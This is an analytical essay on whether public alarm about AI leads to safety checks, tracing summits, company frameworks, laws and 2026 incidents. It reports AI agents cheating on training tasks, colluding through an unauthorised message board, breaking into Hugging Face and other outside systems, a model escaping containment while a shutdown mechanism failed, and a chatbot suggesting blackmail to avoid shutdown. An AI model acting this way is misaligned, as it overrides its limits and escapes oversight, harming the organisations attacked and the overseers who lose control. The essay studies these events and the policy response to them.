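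Most of this lasted, but hardly any of it was risk-checking. Nobody had to test a system before using it. Google had reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, but it never said who was on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether the board checked anything. The lack of checks is partly excusable, because a program that plays *Breakout* needs little safety testing. Attention to AI danger seems to have brought in money for research, and some of that research later made checks possible. The attention also helped to create OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face about ten years later.

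### 2023 to 2025: which checks survived

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the pause letter followed in March 2023. Capability and attention rose too close together for the timing to show which one started the 2023 wave. No major accident had happened by then, which is evidence against incidents as the main cause.

The warnings reached politicians quickly. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament that September. In late October, OpenAI (2023) published an update for the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The update described its progress on voluntary promises from July and its work on a safety framework called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have been planning such rules anyway, but the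 summit at least gave it a deadline for describing them.

The table lists the main checks that governments and companies proposed or adopted within two years of the pause letter.

| Check | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Promises by seven companies to the White House, including outside testing | July 2023 | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Twelve developers had one by 2025, but some later weakened their promises to pause |
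| US executive order making developers report safety tests of the most powerful models | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit, where 28 countries and the EU recognised a potential for catastrophic harm | November 2023 | Later summits followed, but the one in Paris moved away from the subject |
| British and American AI safety institutes | November 2023 | Both still exist, under names without the word "safety" |
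| California's SB 1047, with compulsory tests and legal liability | Passed August 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Adopted 2024 | In effect since August 2025 |

The institutes and the EU rules, which had budgets or statutes behind them, survived best, much as Downs would have expected. The executive order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so it ended more because of an election than because of any loss of public interest. None of the three explanations includes elections as a factor.

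The end of this wave is better evidence of what drives governments' checks than its start, because governments lost interest in the gravest dangers while models kept improving. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) observed that policymakers had discussed existential risk in 2023 and 2024 but had moved away from it at the Paris summit in February 2025, and called this "all to the good". If governments had been responding to the models' capability, their checks should have become stricter.

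The turn at Paris is weaker evidence against the capability explanation than it first appears, because officials can respond only to the capability they believe exists. Brookings also argued that progress had slowed, and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That judgement was out of date within about a year, but officials who agreed with it had little reason to add checks.

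Over the same months, by contrast, more companies adopted safety frameworks, and their tests covered more dangers. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, ruled out further development of a model that still posed a "Critical" risk after safeguards. The April 2025 revision, published two months after Paris, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. The revision loosened other parts, for example by dropping persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracked, but a limit on developing the most dangerous models remained after the alarm of 2023 had faded. In this period, companies seem to have adjusted their testing to what their models could do, while government action followed political changes.

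California was an exception among governments. SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would also have created an oversight board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size rather than how people used them. A year later to the day, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to submit to outside tests.

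SB 53 plausibly resulted from the 2023 wave, because it grew out of the argument over SB 1047. But it came two and a half years after the pause letter, so a two-year limit includes the failed bill and excludes the law that replaced it. The law also affected what companies did. In May 2026, before any break-in, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices met the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A week later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national law building on such state laws, with CAISI, the renamed American institute, as the main federal body for frontier AI safety.

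The EU weakened another part of its law in 2026. Its AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in six days before the amendment came into force. The timing is weak evidence of the effect of attention, because legislators had already settled the amendment and the duties had little to do with escaping agents. But it shows that a check can be weakened during a surge of alarm if the alarm is about something else.

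### 2026 in order

The events of 2026 are the best test so far, because their dates are close enough together to show which came first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks and moves about 150 engineers to security and related work |
| June | The US government orders the suspension of Claude Fable 5 |
| 7–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
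| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its next model, Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the break-in |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 12 September | Leaders of several of the largest AI companies call for slower development |
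| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents and sets deadlines for future disclosures |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a second pause, which lasts until 1 October |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes new rules for training, testing and release |

Two of these checks came before the break-in, and both fit the capability explanation. The American order to suspend Claude Fable 5 arose from the hacking skill of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own effort began two months earlier. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring Anthropic was making training tasks faster than it could vet them, and models were learning to cheat on some of them. The company stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also put security ahead of other work, including research, because its Mythos model had become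 a likely target for skilled attackers and its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

Anthropic published this account on 31 August, after its own models had caused trouble, so it had a reason to stress how early it had acted. It also admitted that the effort had missed a weak point, the tests that other organisations ran on its models, which is where the July incidents happened.

### From the break-in to the August pause

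About 1,200 OpenAI agents were using an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026). The disclosure was news around the world by the next day, when *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) combined reports from three international news agencies. The attack was a focusing event in most respects, although it did little damage.

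The incident explanation fits OpenAI's first steps well. The company immediately stopped its riskiest research, then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The new safeguards also addressed the failure directly. Monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and the company now required it for training and testing with tools on all its most capable models. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being watched, a much larger share than any count of safety staff would suggest.

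But OpenAI's other stated reason for slowing down was Astra's capability. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the "critical" threshold, the first of its models to do so.

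This is probably the clearest case of past attention leading to a check. OpenAI wrote a limit on developing the most dangerous models into its framework during the alarm of 2023, kept a version of it in 2025 when governments were focused on other things, and had to follow it in 2026 because of a model's capabilities. The rule could work without the public knowing about Astra. Still, the company made its cautious judgement seventeen days after disclosing the break-in, and it might have dismissed "cannot rule out" more easily in a quieter month.

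Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that opposed OpenAI's change of corporate structure, thinks the company missed earlier signs. It wrote that the trouble began about two months before the disclosure, while models were in training. If so, OpenAI halted only after a public break-in, despite earlier signs that outsiders knew nothing about. Anthropic, by contrast, had discarded three days of training in February after noticing a model cheating, with no publicity.

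Public pressure seems to have had more influence on what OpenAI revealed. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI then let outsiders in, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days at its offices. OpenAI would have had less reason to invite them if it had only been trying to fix its systems.

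### Incidents that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three occasions when a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and encouraged other developers to search their records. On 4 August, Britain's AISI reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude.

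Anthropic's three incidents had already happened without leading to any new checks. The company began its review only when another company's accident became public. This is some of the best evidence for the attention explanation, though the attention came from inside the industry.

Treating incidents as an independent cause is also a problem, because people find incidents by checking, and a company that searches harder will have more to report. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 records, had missed a fourth case. The company then searched 481 million records and found no others. Similarly, the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September went back to the previous October. The number of disclosed incidents would rise steeply in the summer of 2026 even if agents had misbehaved at a constant rate. The extra disclosures would attract further attention,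 so checking can cause attention as well as follow it.

Fried and Sabin (2026) asked in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* whether weak controls or rapid progress was to blame. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, thought it was "a combination". Many security experts thought basic controls would have prevented a good number of the incidents. If they were right, more capable models had exposed weaknesses that OpenAI could have fixed earlier with ordinary care.

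### Did public alarm cause the September pause?

The dates at first seem to suggest that attention to AI danger led to more caution. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had talked at a staff meeting about pausing jointly with rivals, following resignations and warnings from researchers. Amodei's essay came out the next day. In a Reuters poll that ended on 20 September, 55% of Americans said slower AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models the same day.

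OpenAI did not announce the pause until several days later. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the decision appears to have come hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. A reader would naturally conclude that bad publicity forced the pause.

OpenAI gives an earlier date and a different reason for the pause. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it began on 20 September after monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a mechanism for shutting the model down had also failed. OpenAI would look better for heeding its own monitors than for giving in to the press, but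 it gained nothing by admitting a second escape, so its explanation is fairly credible.

If it is correct, the immediate cause was an incident, and the monitoring that OpenAI had expanded after July probably helped catch it. Public alarm may still have affected how long or broad the pause was. OpenAI had other pressures too. Siddiqui reported that it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing some training may therefore have set it back less than usual.

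The November rules also match the September failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release, and requires models to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The company now trains models without live internet access. EconoTimes adds that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that output also stops if this system breaks down. OpenAI had already published a draft of related ideas during the pause. California sued the company over escaped agents two days before the rules came out, too soon before them for the system to have been designed in response.

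Attention had a more visible effect on which laws OpenAI supported. On 9 September Lehane (2026), who runs the company's public affairs, endorsed four California bills on its behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. One would set standards for AI auditors, and another would provide for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not supported some of the bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. His title borrows Kingdon's idea of a window, which fits the bills well because legislators had written them before the September alarm and had already passed them when OpenAI changed its mind.

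### Why three waves cannot settle it

A researcher with enough data could use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each possible cause contributes to a result. Three waves are far too few. Suppose, with invented scores, that attention was 1, 3 and 5 in the three waves, capability was 1, 2 and 3, and the amount of checking was 2, 6 and 10. Then all of these formulas fit perfectly:

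- checking = 2 × attention
- checking = 4 × capability − 2
- checking = attention + 2 × capability − 1

Attention accounts for everything in the first formula and nothing in the second, while both causes contribute in the third. The scores are not enough to determine which formula is right, and adding incidents as another possible cause would allow even more solutions.

Replacing the three data points with about a dozen yearly figures would not provide a dozen separate tests, because each year's total mostly repeats the last one. An institute that opens in 2023, for example, still exists in 2024. Attention, capability and checking have also all risen since 2013, and two rising series will usually be strongly correlated whether or not one causes the other.

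The two-year limit has a similar weakness. The two years from January 2015, the two years from March 2023 and the months since July 2026 together cover more than a third of the time from the first open letter to December 2026. A check introduced on a random date during that time would therefore have had more than a one in three chance of seeming to follow a wave of attention. The third period has also barely begun, so nobody can yet tell whether the new checks of 2026 will last.

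### Developers and countries compared

There are more developers to compare than waves of attention. Five of the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 are American or belong to an American company, so they face the same Congress and much the same news, but their grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI. A cause that affects every company equally could raise all the grades, but it can't explain why one company's score was four times another's.

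Incidents cannot explain most of the gap either, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Capability explains it better, since the three companies with the highest grades also built the strongest models. But xAI is an exception. Its Grok 4 was among the most capable models available in mid-2025, yet SaferAI gave the company its lowest score that year.

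The beliefs of a company's leaders may matter, but stated concern is a poor guide to what they do. Bareis and colleagues recall that Musk, who runs the company that makes Grok, was calling AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, earlier than almost any other executive. He later signed the pause letter. Yet his company was not near the top, so concern alone was not enough to produce checks. Other possible reasons for the gap include business customers who ask for evidence of safety, how many safety researchers a company employed before it began competing at the frontier, and how much influence they have.

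Competition probably helps preserve the differences. In late November OpenAI proposed shared rules requiring developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before making AI more capable than an agreed level. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The proposal did not specify the level or how a company would show that its safeguards worked.

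The three explanations fit countries even less well. Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, and American companies build the strongest models, but the strictest general AI law is European. Work on that law began years before ChatGPT, and the EU's leading developer, Mistral, had the lowest grade of all. Britain set up a respected institute without passing a law. At a meeting in September, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Condon reported that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He feared losing the lead over China. A country's political system and its rivalries seem to affect its checks at least as much as public attention does.

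### How far each link holds

In 2026, attention led to concern less often than the order of events suggests. Amodei and Altman had known the arguments for a decade, so they learned nothing from September's headlines. Their change of position is easier to explain by what their models had begun to do. Ordinary voters did learn something new, but they had little direct influence on the pauses. Attention probably affected people between these groups most, such as engineers who did not think to search their own records until another company's accident became public.

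Concern about AI has led to checks most reliably where people had decided in advance what would trigger them. The researchers who met at Villa Serbelloni in 1972 postponed their work until machine intelligence had developed further, without saying how far. OpenAI's framework specified a capability level, and the company slowed down when it thought a model might have reached it. The 2023 wave of concern contributed to such rules. Incidents and capability explain the pauses themselves better than public alarm does, but all the evidence comes from two companies over about five months, and much of it from their own accounts.

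The last step, from having checks to having effective ones, is still the weakest. The July break-in led to an outside investigation, which would have been hard to imagine in 2023, but the investigation depended on OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could remove confidential material. Wijk and colleagues stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. Anthropic later offered better terms. Its agreement with METR, which Anthropic described on 9 September, runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Under both arrangements, outsiders can find out what went wrong but can't stop a company from training its next model.

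## How attention can weaken checking

Sinick counted growing awareness of AI danger as a reason for hope, but attention might also weaken the checks on AI or create more risks to check. Some people who argue this think the danger is largely imaginary, while others think it is so serious that politicians should hear less about it until somebody has worked out good rules.

### Companies founded out of fear

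In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) described how a warning can backfire through an "attention hazard", in which merely drawing attention to a powerful idea increases risk, even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a public debate about society's worst weaknesses narrows his search. Bostrom wrote that further discussion can aggravate the hazard "by increasing the idea's salience", and rising salience is the trend that Sinick welcomed. Bostrom thought it possible that even studying existential risk would do more harm than good, though he liked to believe otherwise and went on to publish *Superintelligence* in 2014.

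His example was an enemy who learns from other people's worries that viruses make promising weapons. The people who responded to warnings about AI mostly meant well. Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, and TIME reports that he raised the dangers of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. In 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He thought awareness of the danger was too low, but added that awareness could be "a double edged sword", because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

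In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk has since said that he backed OpenAI because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take safety seriously enough. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with several former colleagues, promising to be more careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after the pause letter he had signed. Hagy (2023) observed that month that Musk and Altman were racing each other to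 build a superintelligent AI, even though they agreed AI could wipe out humanity.

There is therefore good evidence, much of it from the founders themselves, that fear of AI helped to create companies that build it. It is harder to show that AI arrived sooner as a result. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the boom of 2023, when funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which was founded partly because of such talk. Google had most of what it needed to build a similar product and would probably have released one eventually, but nobody knows how much later.

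The effect on checking is also mixed. More competitors mean more pressure to shorten tests, yet the three companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all had founders who worried about the danger from the start. xAI's founders worried from the start too, but the company got an F. OpenAI's founders planned a check before they had anything to test. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He, Musk and Ilya Sutskever were to sit on the board with two outsiders, so the people building the technology would have had three of the five votes.

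Some donors who worry about AI danger have also invested in AI companies, which may weaken checking in another way. Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, provided about half of all charitable funding for AI safety in 2024. A researcher who depends on a donor's grant may hesitate to criticise a company in which that donor has invested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. This conflict of interest is plausible, but Kokotajlo's remark does not show that it has changed anyone's findings.

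### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the sharpest case against the companies in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better method, which is to warn of enormous future dangers. He says these warnings make present dangers such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggest that only the companies can control what they have made.

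His evidence is mostly about timing. Some executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and then did not observe it. In September Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

These events could have happened in that order without any strategy, and Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a written one. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never signed the call for a moratorium. The EU's 2024 Act also included new duties for general-purpose models, these companies' main products. Kayser-Bril is right that officials used to concentrate on present harms, but the White House's main report on AI in 2016 did mention extinction, although it concluded that such long-term fears should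 have little effect on policy.

Scientists have made a similar objection. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risks in public, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Swoboda and colleagues broke this objection into steps. The argument is that talk of existential risk increases investment, lets executives dominate the debate, and turns both companies' public statements and legislation towards the future, which draws attention away from present harms. The researchers found little support for most of these steps. For example, executives in other industries usually play risks down, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But the researchers accepted that some trade-offs are real, since money spent on removing bias from training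 data might do nothing about extinction. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on individual people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the items would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

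Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they made, and a dash means they reported no such rating from that experiment.

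| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after the correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably have looked significant at the 5% level even if none of the effects were real. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

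This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. It also partly supports Sinick, because the headlines did make people take the larger danger a little more seriously. But each participant saw only a few headlines on one occasion. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

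A voter can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can investigate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction distorts institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, while its rules for general-purpose models stayed in force. Kayser-Bril would predict this pattern, but it would also result if European companies had lobbied harder against the duties that applied to them, so distraction at the level of institutions is still only plausible.

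### Panic and bad rules

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks the alarm itself is the problem. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that editors publish frightening stories because people read them. A *Guardian* writer reported that an article on worst cases for AI had five times as many readers as one on best cases. Weiss-Blatt adds that Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried financed hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, and that journalists rarely mention this. She argues that people who believe human survival is at stake will accept almost any measure, including surveillance of computers, a ban on open-source models, criminal liability for developers and air strikes on data centres.

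Her point about editors' incentives is persuasive, but existential risk appeared in only about 2.8% of English-language articles on AI between 2022 and 2024. The extreme proposals on her list have also had little success. California's governor vetoed even compulsory safety tests, and President Trump revoked the federal order that made developers report test results. The American order to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a better candidate for a hasty rule, since it came within days of the model's launch. But officials were responding to the model's real skill at hacking, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was proportionate.

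Alarm has distorted the rules for other technologies and could do the same for AI. Mad cow disease, for example, helped to turn Europeans against genetically modified food. Weiss-Blatt sensibly advises journalists to report who pays for a warning, and the same advice applies to reassurance from companies. But a warning's funding does not determine whether it is true. Since July 2026, "imagined" has also not been a good description of the fear that AI agents might escape their developers' control.

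Alarm may also have contributed to violence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and a Substack account bearing the suspect's name had discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". One attack is not enough evidence that warnings cause violence, and OpenAI benefits when people associate its critics with the attack.

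### Leicht's case against seeking attention

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht takes the risks seriously but advises against making most of them a popular cause. He argues that once voters care about some aspect of AI, policy on it depends more on the economy and the public mood than on the merits. He expects people to blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it, and politicians to fit AI into the message they already have, as Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations, did when he backed a pause. The risks Leicht considers most pressing, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act unpredictably, may give few visible signs until something goes badly wrong.

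Leicht thinks this matters most where a rule has to be precise. A heavy-handed law on frontier models could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, which would reduce the public's influence over them. Outside graders cannot test systems kept in-house, so a law intended to increase checking could reduce it. He would rather have experts and companies quietly agree on safety rules and treaties. For issues that voters are bound to notice, such as jobs, he recommends preparing good policies before voters get angry.

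The polls support his view of where attention goes. In the 2025 message test, messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. The public's most intense objection to AI is to data centres. The Hugging Face break-in is a partial exception, because it was a widely reported sign of unpredictable behaviour.

There is less evidence that popular attention produces worse safety law. Leicht's main example is a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He calls it incoherent but gives it almost no chance of passing. The California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 suggest a better outcome, because legislators had worked out the details before the alarm.

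Culpepper's research on business power found that companies tend to get the rules they want when voters are not watching, which counts against Leicht's advice. Leicht replies that supporters of regulation now have money and good connections in Washington, unlike small charities fighting big tobacco. He also expects companies to compromise for fear of what angry voters would otherwise demand. If so, even the quiet agreements he recommends depend on the prospect of public attention. He admits that delaying the public's say troubles him on democratic grounds, but argues that elected officials deserve some time to produce a record that voters can judge.

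### Paying for attention

ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, pays popular video makers to discuss the danger of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of the science series *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A separate programme supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they made was about AI's effects on society.

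These figures show that the campaigns can buy an audience, but not whether viewers changed their minds, contacted a politician or remembered the video a week later. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best available guide to the effect on viewers. In them, five headlines raised belief in AI's capability for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A video might have a larger effect, but nobody seems to have measured whether any such effect lasts.

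The campaigns could also do harm by rewarding exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. This is the incentive Weiss-Blatt describes, although the extra viewers did learn about a real test.

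### An agreement to slow down, or a conspiracy?

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

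The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, does not think AI is safe. He said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, since American law generally protects joint requests to the government. To win, they will have to show that the four companies made an agreement, because competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately. If they do, concern for safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap work would endanger the public.

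Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which conversations the government considers legally safe, but they could still face private lawsuits like this one.

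The suit could weaken checking if lawyers advise companies to stop sharing test results or agreeing on standards. It has not silenced the companies so far, since OpenAI proposed shared safety rules in late November. But it gives every executive a reason to be careful about publicly supporting a rival's warning, and the September statements carried weight largely because rivals agreed so quickly.

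### Partisan or stale

An exemption would need political support, and Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. Fortune reports that he has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that large sums going to opposing camps had polarised the field, so policymakers either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it.

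The public is less divided. In an AP-NORC poll in September, Democrats were about 25 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast, but majorities of both wanted the government to keep it under human control. Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader both supported a declaration of AI policy priorities in 2026. The gap between the parties may have existed before the September warnings, and one poll cannot show whether it is growing.

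The partisan gap over AI could grow as much as the one over climate change did. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun. Ten years later they were more than 30 points apart. Party leaders and industry groups had taken sides in the meantime, so attention was not the only cause. Leaders and campaign groups are now taking sides on AI, and voters could plausibly follow.

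Interest can also fade without a partisan quarrel, as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. This happened among governments before the 2025 Paris summit. Americans' worry about AI dipped in Gallup's polls at about the same time but had almost fully returned by 2026, so worry can evidently recover after a lull. However, Kayser-Bril now cites the unheeded pause letter of 2023 as a reason to distrust what AI executives say about the danger.
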